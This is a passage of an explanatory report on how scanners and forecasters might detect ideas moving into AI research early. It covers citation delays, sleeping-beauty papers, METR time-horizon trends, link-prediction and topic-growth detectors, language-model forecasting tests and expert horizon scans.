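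That system was supposed to compare each paper with earlier work, but when Liu and Zhai gave it the comparison material for a different, randomly chosen paper, the correlation hardly changed. The correlation vanished when they looked only at papers the conference had accepted. The system had apparently learned to recognise good papers, and its scores matched the reviewers' originality ratings because the reviewers had nearly always rejected the papers they called unoriginal. Tags on recommended papers could have the same problem, since experts write them for papers they already admire.

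Liu and Zhai therefore propose tests that need no expert labels. They keep the paper the same and change the collection of earlier work it is compared with. A novelty score should fall if the collection includes a copy of the paper, rise if it covers a less relevant subject, and fall if it is more recent. They tested ten systems on AI papers, and none did well on every test. The ten did not include atypicality or the disruption index.

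The strongest measure, a simple distance between texts, always detected an exact copy. But when Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and scattered them among other papers, the paper's score fell in only 66% of cases. They also collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier work that undercut a paper's claim to be new. Adding that work to the papers used for comparison lowered the score in only 25% of cases.

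These tests measure a paper's novelty relative to a particular body of earlier work, so they are well suited to detecting ideas imported from other fields. An idea borrowed from physics should look new compared with earlier AI papers but familiar compared with physics papers. A scanner that compared papers only with earlier AI work couldn't distinguish an import from an idea that was new to everyone, or from a paper that was merely odd.

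## How soon does a cross-field idea become visible?

An idea that crosses fields usually takes at least three or four years to stand out in citation counts, and occasionally it takes decades. Meanwhile, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A scanner that relies on citations to confirm the ideas it flags will often be late, and some advances produce nothing to scan until they are finished.

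### Late citations

The best evidence on the delay comes from Wang and colleagues, who tracked citations to 661,643 articles from 2001 for 15 years. They scored each article's novelty by counting the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together. They called articles in the top 1% of their field by this score highly novel, and other articles with at least one new pair moderately novel. The table compares both groups with articles that had no new pair, after adjusting for field, team size, international collaboration and number of references. A hit is a paper in the top 1% of its field and year by citations.

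| | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely to be a hit, counting citations over | under 3 years | under 5 years |
| More likely to be a hit, counting citations over | 4 years or more | 9 years or more |
| Odds of being a hit after 15 years | 57% higher | 13% higher |
| Odds, counting only citations from its own field | no clear difference | 11% lower |
| Odds, counting only citations from other fields | 95% higher | 37% higher |

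A scanner that checked its flags against citations after two years would therefore tend to drop the papers it should keep. Waiting 15 years would help only a little. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a hit in that time, odds 57% higher give a highly novel paper a chance of about 1.6%. Even that estimate is too high, because the novelty score excludes new pairs that nobody reused within three years.

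Novel papers are also riskier. Compared with papers that had no new pair, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of being in the most-cited tenth rather than the middle 80%, but also 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth.

The advantage of highly novel papers came from citations from other fields. In their own field, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be hits during the first seven years, and later they only caught up. Wang and colleagues suggest that specialists resist unfamiliar approaches or need longer to absorb them. Part of the delay is unrelated to novelty, because papers of all kinds get fewer citations a year from other fields than from their own until about the eighth year.

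Total citation counts can hide early interest from another field. A physics paper that AI researchers have just begun to cite may have an unremarkable total, and so may an AI paper first cited by neuroscientists. Someone scanning for these advances would do better to count citations from each field separately.

Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factors (average citations per recent article) were about 17% lower than for comparable papers, which suggests that leading journals are wary of novel work. This isn't a reason for a scanner to avoid leading journals, because before adjusting for other differences between papers, novel papers appeared in journals with higher impact factors than other papers did.

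These delays may be shorter in AI today, since the articles date from 2001 and AI researchers now post preprints and respond to them within months. But faster publishing doesn't help much while nobody is interested in an idea.

### Sleeping beauties

A sleeping beauty is a paper that researchers hardly cite for years and then suddenly cite a great deal. The sudden rise is its awakening. Earlier studies had to choose arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must sleep and how many citations it must then collect. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided this in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* with a score called the beauty coefficient:

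B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = m

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, and m is the year in which the paper receives the most. The line ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t/m represents steady growth from the first year to the peak. Each year adds ℓₜ − cₜ to the score, divided by cₜ (or by 1 if cₜ is 0), so early citations lower the score sharply.

Suppose a paper's annual citations peak at 50 in year 10, so the line rises by five a year. If nobody cites the paper before the peak, B is 5 × (0 + 1 + … + 9), or 225. If it gets five citations a year from year 1 until the peak, B is only 36. If its citations grow exactly along the line, B is zero. The awakening is the year when the citation curve is furthest from the line.

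Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science, covering more than a century of natural and social science. They found a continuous range of scores, with a few enormous values and no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Real physics papers scored in the thousands, but when the researchers shuffled citations at random among physics papers while preserving their order in time, the highest score was 30.

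Karl Pearson's 1901 article on fitting lines and planes to points is near the top of the list. It is an early source for principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to a few that capture most of the variation. Machine learning researchers now use the method routinely. The article's awakening came in 2002, but the method was well known long before then, so a late awakening doesn't always mean that people had overlooked the idea. They may have used it for decades without citing the original.

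The most extreme sleeping beauties usually became important outside their own disciplines. Among the top 1,000, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, a much larger share than other papers did. Three of the top 15 appeared in *Physical Review*, but they didn't rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from the journals of the American Physical Society. Someone who followed only those journals would have missed their rise.

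"Other disciplines" can mean close neighbours here, because the database divides physics and medicine into many categories. But some ideas did move between distant fields. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships and conflict in a small group. Hardly anyone cited it for about 30 years, until network researchers adopted his data as a standard test for programs that find communities. His data happened to be the small, well-documented example they needed.

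Many sleeping papers may also have practical uses. For *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) searched for papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. He found 389 in physics, 53% of them in journals classified under an applied field, such as applied physics or materials science. In chemistry the share was around 70%. He calls such papers potential "sleeping innovations". One example is a 1994 theoretical paper on flat sheets of silicon atoms, written by two researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT. It slept for almost 15 years before researchers working on similar sheets of carbon took an interest. But a journal's category shows only that a paper might have a use, not that anyone has built anything with it.

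### Watching for the awakening

Identifying these papers while they sleep is nearly impossible. Van Raan's 389 came from just over a million physics papers that had been equally quiet for ten years, so about one in 2,700 woke. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, van Raan and Winnink (2019) found 5,247 papers that woke after five quiet years, against nearly 4.3 million that didn't, or about one in 800. The chance of waking also drops quickly with time. In their most recent data, papers that woke after sleeping twice as long were only about an eighth as common.

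A scanner should therefore track when a paper starts to attract citations, as well as when it is published. For imports into AI, it should look for a first citation from an AI paper, followed by citations from other AI groups with no connection to the first. That way, it wouldn't have to guess which of a million rarely cited physics papers might be useful, because AI researchers would already have picked a few. It would also detect ideas published before it was built, which a scanner that scored only new papers would miss.

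A live scanner would need a simpler measure than the beauty coefficient, which nobody can calculate until a paper's citations have peaked. It could, for example, send an alert when the number of AI papers citing an outside work rises from zero to three within a year. The threshold should be higher than one because a first citation may be only a passing mention in an introduction. False alarms can also occur when citations rise suddenly because researchers want a convenient dataset, as with Zachary's paper.

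A slow increase in citations may also give some warning before the jump. Van Raan and Winnink found that the average sleeping beauty is cited slightly more each year before its sudden rise. But many other papers go from no citations to one or two a year and never take off, so the increase would be a weak signal on its own.

Patents might offer an earlier signal. Van Raan and Winnink report that inventors cite a growing share of medical "sleeping beauties", papers that receive few early citations, before scientists take notice of them. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) covers about 919,000 papers cited by American patents and finds that, for most of them, patent citations trailed citations from other papers by a median of six years. Both results can be right, because sleeping beauties have so few early citations from other papers that a patent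 can cite them before scientific interest grows. Ke may also overstate the delay by dating each citation to the year the patent was granted, which can be years after the inventor applied. Patents may therefore help with papers that scientists have neglected, but for most papers they would confirm interest that is already visible.

AI papers can also need a second look. A scanner that flagged the 2015 diffusion paper at publication would have had to keep it on a list for five years and recheck it whenever a new group built on it.

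### How far AI moves in the meantime

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers estimate how long a human expert takes on each task. They then fit a curve to each model's results that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert two hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

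Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers testers can check. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

A highly novel paper needs roughly three years to overcome its early disadvantage in citations. If the trend continued for that long, horizons would double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold. Diffusion models took about two years to go from producing competitive images to wide use. Over two years at the current rate, horizons would double nearly seven times, or grow by a factor of about 100.

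The lengths of the time horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

It is also unclear how well the trend applies to ordinary research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are much shorter on real work. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for research inside the company,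 and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. But even if horizons doubled only once a year, they would grow eightfold in three years, so a warning that depended on three years of citations would still concern a very different generation of models.

The comparison has limits because time horizons measure how fast models improve, while citation delays measure how fast people notice an idea. Better models don't automatically draw attention to physicists' papers, but they could shorten both the time an idea goes unnoticed and the time it then takes to become a finished capability, if researchers use them to search old literature and run experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR assessment of Anthropic, the company that develops the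 Claude models. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Delays measured on papers from 2001 may therefore be too long for AI now, but the time left to act on a warning is probably shrinking too.

### Advances that leave no early trace

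A physics paper can appear unused to outsiders while a company is already applying its method in a large training run. Outside assessments reveal only some of what companies do in private. Newsroom America describes METR's study of Anthropic as heavily redacted, and METR's regular time-horizon measurements cover only public models, so they omit any stronger models still in internal use.

Results that AI systems find can also appear all at once. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a set of papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about lattices, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, are very hard to solve, and cryptographers use this difficulty to protect data against future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic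 found the results with unreleased Claude models.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial in n, a measure of the size of that structure. It grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the quasi-polynomial running time from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps, but the exponential one from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that the running time also grows exponentially with the lattice's rank, so the practical effect may depend on whether someone can improve that part.

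The attack doesn't break current systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, says the attack needs vastly more computation against current US standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But the panel expects improvements to the attack soon.

Anthropic shared the results with several of the panel's members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The public had even less notice, and it came from a leak. According to Aaronson, a cryptocurrency executive posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it, and someone used AI models to guess the title.

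The AI systems in this case were producing results for cryptography rather than taking ideas from it, so this was not a cross-field import. But it shows how a scanner can miss the steps between an idea and a capability. Human researchers often publish partial results and improve on one another's methods, which gives a scanner several papers to find. Here the first paper already contained the finished attack. A scanner might have listed structured lattices as a possible weak point, because cryptographers already suspected that the extra structure allowed more attacks. But it would have had no earlier paper from Anthropic's project to help it predict when an attack would come.

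Even less has been published about some other discoveries. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet over recent months. These discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies have not published the details. They promptly told the US government, which mentioned the discoveries publicly on 2 December. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

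Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Capability evaluation can give warning of such a discovery months before a scanner could flag a paper about it, but only if the company tells someone what it found.

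## Can the next fast-growing topic or combination be forecast?

Because citations arrive late, several groups have tried to forecast where research will go next. Their systems do much better than chance at identifying topics that are about to grow, but these topics usually already have a name and dozens of papers. Forecasting a combination that nobody has published is much harder, and the tests so far give little reason to expect a list of candidates short enough for people to check.

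The systems differ in what they forecast. Some look for two ideas that no paper has yet combined. Others estimate how much attention a paper, or a new pair of ideas, will receive. The most successful ones forecast which existing topics will grow. Since 2025, researchers have also asked language models to write forecasts of what a field will do next.

### Missing links between ideas

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, and the other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold, have unusually thick blood. Together they suggested that fish oil might treat the syndrome, which nobody had proposed. More generally, if one literature shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C.

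A scanner for cross-field imports would have to do something similar, since it also looks for fields that could help each other but whose researchers don't read each other's papers. Such a search produces too many candidates, because nearly any two medical subjects have some linking term B in common, and most of the links this suggests are worthless.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes a later version from materials science. In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program on 3.3 million abstracts and used it to list the 50 materials most likely to be thermoelectric, meaning that they turn heat into electricity. The listed materials were eight times as likely as random ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. But many random materials are obviously unsuitable. Compared with random materials that had a band gap, an electronic property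 that helps rule out unsuitable ones, the listed materials were only three times as likely to be studied.

In 2023, Mario Krenn and colleagues built a link-prediction test for AI research. They built a network of more than 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 AI papers, joining two concepts if a paper mentioned both. A program takes the network as it stood in a past year and ranks the unjoined pairs by how likely a later paper is to join them. Of the ten methods they tried, the best used carefully chosen features of the concept network rather than relying entirely on a neural network.

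Researchers usually score such rankings by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen non-link. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A model can have a high AUC even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose no paper has yet joined any of a million pairs of concepts, and papers will join 100 of them in the next three years. A model with an AUC of 0.95 might catch half of those 100 while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 50 real links and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in 200 would be right, which is still about 50 times the rate from picking pairs at random (a lift of 50). If real links were ten times rarer, the AUC would stay the same, but only one flag in 2,000 would be right.

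Real networks are larger than this. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026) describes one built from 58 million papers in all sciences, with 123,128 concepts and 168 million joined pairs. That leaves about 7.4 billion unjoined pairs, so a model that wrongly flagged only one in a million of them would raise about 7,400 false alarms.

Using random non-links for comparison also inflates the score. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019), an early version of their surprisal study, reports an AUC of 0.95 for new combinations of patent categories, but the comparison was again with random combinations, which are easy to tell apart from real ones. A scanner's user needs help choosing among plausible combinations.

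*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to that. It uses about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025. For each new paper, a system ranks every earlier paper by how often later authors will build on both that paper and the new one. The score is R-precision, which, when ten earlier papers are correct answers, is the share of the system's top ten that are correct. The best system, an AI agent that spent up to 12 hours designing and testing its own ranking methods, scored 0.19. Ranking earlier papers by their similarity to the new paper's references scored 0.16, and ranking them by popularity scored 0.01.

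About a fifth of the forecast combinations were right, which is impressive given the number of possible answers. However, the similarity method did nearly as well as the agent, which suggests that the predictable combinations are mostly between similar topics. A method that favours similar papers will rank an idea from a distant field, such as statistical physics, near the bottom.

### Which ideas will attract attention?

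In 2021 James Weis and Joseph Jacobson described DELPHI, a program that estimates which biotechnology papers will later rank in the top 5% by position in the citation network, using features such as how citations and collaborations change over time. In a blinded retrospective test, it identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. This 95% recall was measured only on famous successes, so it doesn't show how many other papers the program would have flagged. DELPHI also needs a published paper to score, so it can't forecast ideas that haven't yet appeared in one.

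Gu and Krenn forecast the impact of pairs of concepts that no paper has joined yet. For each pair, their system computes 141 features from the network, such as how well connected each concept is and how often researchers cite papers that mention it. A neural network then estimates whether papers joining the pair will collect at least ten citations within three years.

To test whether such pairs lead to good ideas, Gu and Krenn asked research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate short project proposals written by GPT-4. Each proposal combined the leader's work with that of an unnamed colleague. A third of the proposals used a pair of concepts with high predicted impact, a third used a random pair, and a third used only the titles of the two researchers' papers. In total, 110 leaders rated 4,451 proposals from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

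| Source of the proposal | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with high predicted impact | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| Random pair | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Paper titles only | 2.41 | 26.2% |

Choosing concept pairs by predicted impact didn't help. If anything, the experts preferred the random pairs, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This may be partly because the impact model favours concepts that are already heavily cited, which the experts tended to find less interesting. GPT-4 may also have influenced the proposals so much that the choice of concepts hardly mattered.

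The leaders also gave lower ratings when the proposed colleague worked in a more distant field. Gu and Krenn point out that this could reflect either a dislike of interdisciplinary projects or a preference for one's own subject. In both cases, specialists who review a scanner's flagged papers may underrate those from distant fields, which the scanner is meant to find.

A second neural network, trained on the leaders' ratings, did better. Of the proposals it ranked in the top five, 49% earned a 4 or 5, about twice the overall share. Its AUC was only 0.63, but because about a quarter of all proposals were interesting, even a weak ranking produced a useful list. This is the reverse of the problem with missing links. GPT-4o, which ranked the proposals without seeing any ratings, had a higher AUC (0.67) but a slightly worse top five (46%).

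### Which topics will grow?

In 2018, Angelo Salatino, Francesco Osborne and Enrico Motta published AUGUR, a system meant to detect topics in computer science before they have names. It looks for groups of existing topics that researchers are combining at an increasing pace, on the theory that a new topic is about to emerge from them. According to Gracia's review, they checked the groups against 1,408 topics that first reached five papers between 2000 and 2011. Precision reached 0.86 and recall 0.76 in the early years, and both fell later.

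These are the best published figures for anything like a forecast of new combinations. But AUGUR forecasts the neighbourhood in which a new topic will appear, not the idea itself, and a match only requires that a topic with the right ancestors appear within two years. It also depends on a classification of computer science that its makers published in 2018, which may introduce some hindsight. It combines only computer science topics, so it cannot forecast imports from physics or biology.

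In 2020, Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and Dewey Murdick sorted papers in Scopus, a large commercial database, into about 100,000 communities without using topic names. They then forecast which communities would grow exceptionally over three years. They judged the forecasts against a critical success index of 25%, the threshold used by FUSE, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The index is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, so a system with 20 hits, 30 misses and 30 false alarms would just pass. Gracia reports that their forecasts passed in six of nine scientific domains.

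They also named ten communities they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score the predictions once the 2021 data were available. Gracia looked for that scoring and did not find it.

The test closest to the subject of AI advances comes from Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Their early-warning rule flags a topic that meets four conditions:

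- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They applied the rule to 223 topics as of 2022 and counted a topic as a success if its yearly papers at least tripled at some point between 2023 and 2025. Thirty topics did so, a base rate of 13.5%. The rule flagged 71 topics, of which 19 tripled, giving a precision of 27%, a recall of 63% and a lift of 2. The critical success index is 23%, slightly below the FUSE threshold, although the two studies define growth differently.

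Some of the growth reflects the expansion of the whole field. Khanbayov and Kurban say their threshold doesn't depend on the field's overall growth, but the five conferences together published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. A topic's paper count could therefore triple if its share of papers rose by about a third.

The test also has leakage, meaning that information from after the forecast date got into the forecast. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after looking at five famous cases. Two of these, large language models and a technique for rendering three-dimensional scenes, surged during the test years. The true precision may therefore be lower than measured.

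Timing is the bigger problem for a scanner. These conferences had almost no papers on diffusion models before 2021 and about 128 in 2022. The rule could not have flagged the topic until the method had produced competitive images, and perhaps not until companies were training large image generators. The topics it flags for 2026 to 2028 include reasoning models, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. All three were already well known in AI when Khanbayov and Kurban published the list in June 2026.

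Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) report a much earlier signal. They built networks of papers that later authors cite together, using only what was known in each year, and searched for a pattern that comes before major discoveries. According to Gracia's summary, the pattern appeared on average more than five years before the papers that announced 21 prize-winning breakthroughs between 1984 and 2014. That lead would be very useful, but the test, like DELPHI's, started from known successes, so it can't show how often the pattern appears without a major discovery following.

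Any of these systems should at least forecast better than a straight-line extension of past trends. Ajith and colleagues forecast how the share of papers on each of 4,334 pairs of AI topics would change from one year to the next. Extending each pair's past trend explained 19% of the variation, more than forecasts based on citations or authors' track records. This method can only forecast the growth of existing combinations, since a pair with no papers has no trend to extend.

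### A detector with its forecasts under seal

Gracia's study is the most careful attempt so far to measure whether such a system works. It uses PubMed, a database of about 40 million biomedical records. On 30 June of each year from 2017 to 2022, a detector picks the 20 topics it considers most likely to take off, which makes 120 places in total. The scoring compares each topic's number of papers three years later with the number in the year before the list:

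- A topic is a success if its papers at least triple and reach 100 a year.
- It is a failure if they fall by 30% or more.
- Anything in between counts as neither.

Tripling is much harder for biomedical topics than for topics at AI conferences, because the typical biomedical topic grew by only 18% over such a period. About one biomedical topic in 70 tripled.

| Method | Successes in 120 places | Failures |
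|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection | 45 | 10 |
| Random choice from the detector's candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The detector | 85 | 3 |

The detector first narrows all topics down to a set of candidates and then ranks them. The fair baseline for the ranking is a random choice among the candidates, which already produces 26.7 successes. Ranking multiplies that success rate by 3.2. The narrowing, which Gracia doesn't describe, multiplies the success rate by about 16 and so accounts for most of the combined lift of about 50.

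Burst detection, a public method from 2002 that anyone can build, treats a topic's papers as a stream that switches between slow and fast states, and flags a switch to the fast state. It found 45 successes when choosing from all topics, 25 times as many as chance, and was right about more than a third of the topics it listed. This result shouldn't be compared with the 26.7, because Gracia doesn't report how burst detection performs among the detector's candidates.

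Gracia also averaged atypicality and disruption index scores over each topic's papers. Neither average predicted growth among the candidates better than chance. Gracia's explanation is that these scores describe the kind of contribution a paper makes, while growth is what later happens to the whole topic, so a routine paper can belong to a booming topic. The result is discouraging for forecasting growth from unusual combinations, but its numbers are unpublished and it relies on a rough approximation of atypicality. It also reveals little about single papers, because averaging would hide one atypical paper that brings a new idea into a topic.

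Several checks support the main result. Gracia changed the scoring rule in nine ways, for example by requiring a doubling or waiting four years, and the detector still found between 2.5 and 5 times as many successes as expected by chance. To measure how much trying many methods could inflate the score, Gracia also shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and took the best score among all the methods each time. That score never exceeded 47 successes.

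The reasons for caution are also substantial:

- Gracia developed the detector over months while knowing which topics had succeeded.
- The method is secret. It belongs to Loxyn, a French company that sells the detector's lists and in which Gracia has a financial interest.
- The 85 successes include repeats. After merging names for the same thing, they cover 59 topics.
- The scored results are all biomedical. Outside medicine Gracia offers only a few well-known cases, such as dating the rise of large language models to 2019.

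Growth also doesn't show whether an idea works. Gracia examined 125 experimental drugs, 16 of which later failed, and tested whether the strength of the early signal distinguished the failures from the rest. The AUC was 0.496, no better than chance. A scanner for dangerous capabilities would have the same problem, because a topic that many researchers work on may never lead to a working system.

A comparison with eight research funders suggests that grants may provide earlier signs of successful topics. Of the 20 topics each funder named in the most grants, 21% to 36% were successes, compared with 71% of the detector's choices. Gracia matched grants to topics by exact name, which may be unfair to funders, since many grants describe a topic without naming it. But grants often named successful topics before the detector listed them. The NIH had done so for 56 of 63 successful topics, typically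 by nearly five years. Funders support so many topics, though, that a grant by itself is a weak sign.

Retrospective tests can easily make a forecasting method look better than it is, so Gracia has also made sealed forecasts, which fix the list and the scoring rule before anyone can know the outcome. Gracia computed a cryptographic fingerprint of each list, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file, and had it timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain. The lists stay secret until Gracia scores them, and readers can then use the fingerprints to check that nobody has changed them.

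There are six sealed lists of 20 topics each. Two of them, sealed on 7 October 2026, use exactly the program that scored 85 and come due in early 2029 and early 2030. If the past rate holds, each of these two should contain about 14 successes, versus four or five by chance. Gracia has promised to publish the result as a failure if the lists don't beat chance. Declaring all six lists in advance also matters, because someone who secretly sealed 50 could later reveal only the best.

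The seals aren't perfect. The list due in 2029 describes the literature as of June 2025, but Gracia sealed it 15 months later, when much of the later work had already been published. For the list due in 2030, the delay was three months.

### How the future leaks into the past

Some measures obviously use data from the period they are meant to predict. Varga (2018), in *Novelty and Foreseeing Research Trends*, scored astronomy papers by whether the combinations of works they cited became more popular over the next seven years. Like the prescience measure, this score predicts citations well but, as Varga notes, comes too late for forecasting.

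Some leaks of later data into a forecasting test are easy to miss. Gracia found that one revision of the detector had been checked against data up to 2025, so its results for topics from 2021 reflected the later decline of COVID-19 research. Without that information, the revised version did much worse than the original. By the time Gracia found this, one of the six sealed lists already used the revised version.

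Gracia's tests of past years use PubMed as it stands in 2026, including records that librarians added or corrected after the forecast dates. Ambiguous abbreviations also cause errors. "SOF" can mean sofosbuvir, a hepatitis drug, but embryologists have used it since the 1970s for a fluid in which they grow embryos. When Gracia checked the papers that seemed to mark the drug's early rise, 26 of 34 were about something else. Saving a copy of the database on each forecast date would prevent the problem of later changes, but not the confusion over abbreviations.

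Official labels can also appear years after a topic starts growing. PubMed's librarians index papers with a fixed vocabulary, and Gracia compared the dates when five topics began to grow with those when the librarians created terms for them.

| Topic | Start of the rise | Official term |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial transcriptomics | December 2018 | January 2026 |
| Federated learning | September 2020 | January 2025 |
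| Graph neural networks | December 2020 | January 2025 |
| Tirzepatide | December 2020 | January 2025 |
| Long COVID | January 2022 | January 2023 |

Two of these are AI methods that medical researchers adopted. A scanner that waited for the official term would have detected them more than four years after they began to spread in medicine. However, Gracia worked out the starting dates in hindsight, and in a sixth case the official term came first. A new term can also cause a false alarm, because it sometimes covers old work. One term had 1,411 papers on the day it was created, which an automated scanner would register as a sudden boom.

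Concept networks also miss ideas that only a handful of people have written about. Gu and Krenn admitted a two-word concept only if at least nine papers used it, to keep out meaningless phrases. Their system can therefore forecast a link between two established ideas, but not a link to an idea below that threshold. In 2015, "diffusion model" in its new sense would have been such an idea.

### Language models as forecasters

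Language models don't need a fixed vocabulary, so in principle they could describe a combination that has no name. The tests from 2026 suggest the models produce plausible forecasts more easily than accurate ones.

In one part of PreScience, a model receives the main references of a real future paper and has to write its title and abstract. Another model rates how closely they match the real ones on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.6, and a version that could search the earlier literature averaged 5.9. Submitting one of the references as the answer scored 4.3. But the model already has the most valuable information, which is the list of earlier works the paper will combine. When the systems had to predict those works from the authors' names and past publications, the best R-precision was 0.07.

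Ajith and colleagues also had their systems generate a full year of imaginary AI papers. These were less varied than the real papers from the same months, and they grew more alike over time. That is a serious weakness for scanning, where the most important papers are the ones that don't resemble the rest.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, tested open-ended forecasts. In each trial, a model read recent papers on one of 52 machine learning topics and proposed five ideas, and a second model checked whether papers from roughly the next three months matched them. With the best method, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of trials, and 30% of its ideas matched. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, had at least one match in 95% of trials, and 55% of its ideas matched.

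The small model probably wasn't the better forecaster, because its ideas were much vaguer and vague ideas match more papers. The match rate was 21% for the most specific forecasts and 41% for the broadest. Li and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference between the models is due to vagueness. People also found matching hard, and in an earlier round human judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict.

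*ForeSci* narrows the choices to make scoring easier. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions about four areas of AI, such as which of several research directions would gain momentum after a cut-off date in late 2025. They compared plain language models with research agents that could search a library of earlier papers. The plain models scored between 0.59 and 0.63 out of 1 for agreement with what happened later, and the best agents scored between 0.64 and 0.66.

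The agents' answers were usually more persuasive, though. In one case an agent supported its decisions well with earlier papers, scoring 0.89 for evidence but only 0.20 for agreement with the future. It had ranked the testing of robots and other embodied systems last because the tools were immature, whereas the reference answer treated the same gap as the most urgent problem. Tian and colleagues found that requiring agents to check the step from evidence to decision raised their agreement scores by about 0.03. A scanner that used such agents would need to score their forecasts as well as read their reasons.

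These tests didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But newer models are harder to test on past data, because they may have been trained on the papers they are supposed to predict. Tian and colleagues searched 5,000 answers from two commercial models for names that appeared only after the cut-off and found no confirmed leaks. That check would miss a model that had learned about a later trend but didn't use any of the new names. Li and colleagues recommend collecting forecasts before the papers exist. Testing language models this way, with forecasts three or four months ahead, could produce results within half a year, long before Gracia's lists can be checked.

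## How well have expert horizon scans performed?

Most horizon scans still rely on panels of experts, and researchers have seldom checked how the panels' picks turned out. The most complete audit covered a British health service, where experts did about 2.4 times better than chance, but six in seven of their warnings were false alarms. Scanning distant fields for ideas that could move into AI is harder, and nobody seems to have audited a scan of that kind.

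### How a panel makes its list

William Sutherland and other conservation scientists have scanned for new threats and opportunities every year since 2009. They use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score items anonymously, discuss them and then score them again. About 25 people take part over several months.

1. Each participant searches papers, reports, websites and conferences, then anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues. An issue should be new, plausible and potentially important for conservation worldwide.

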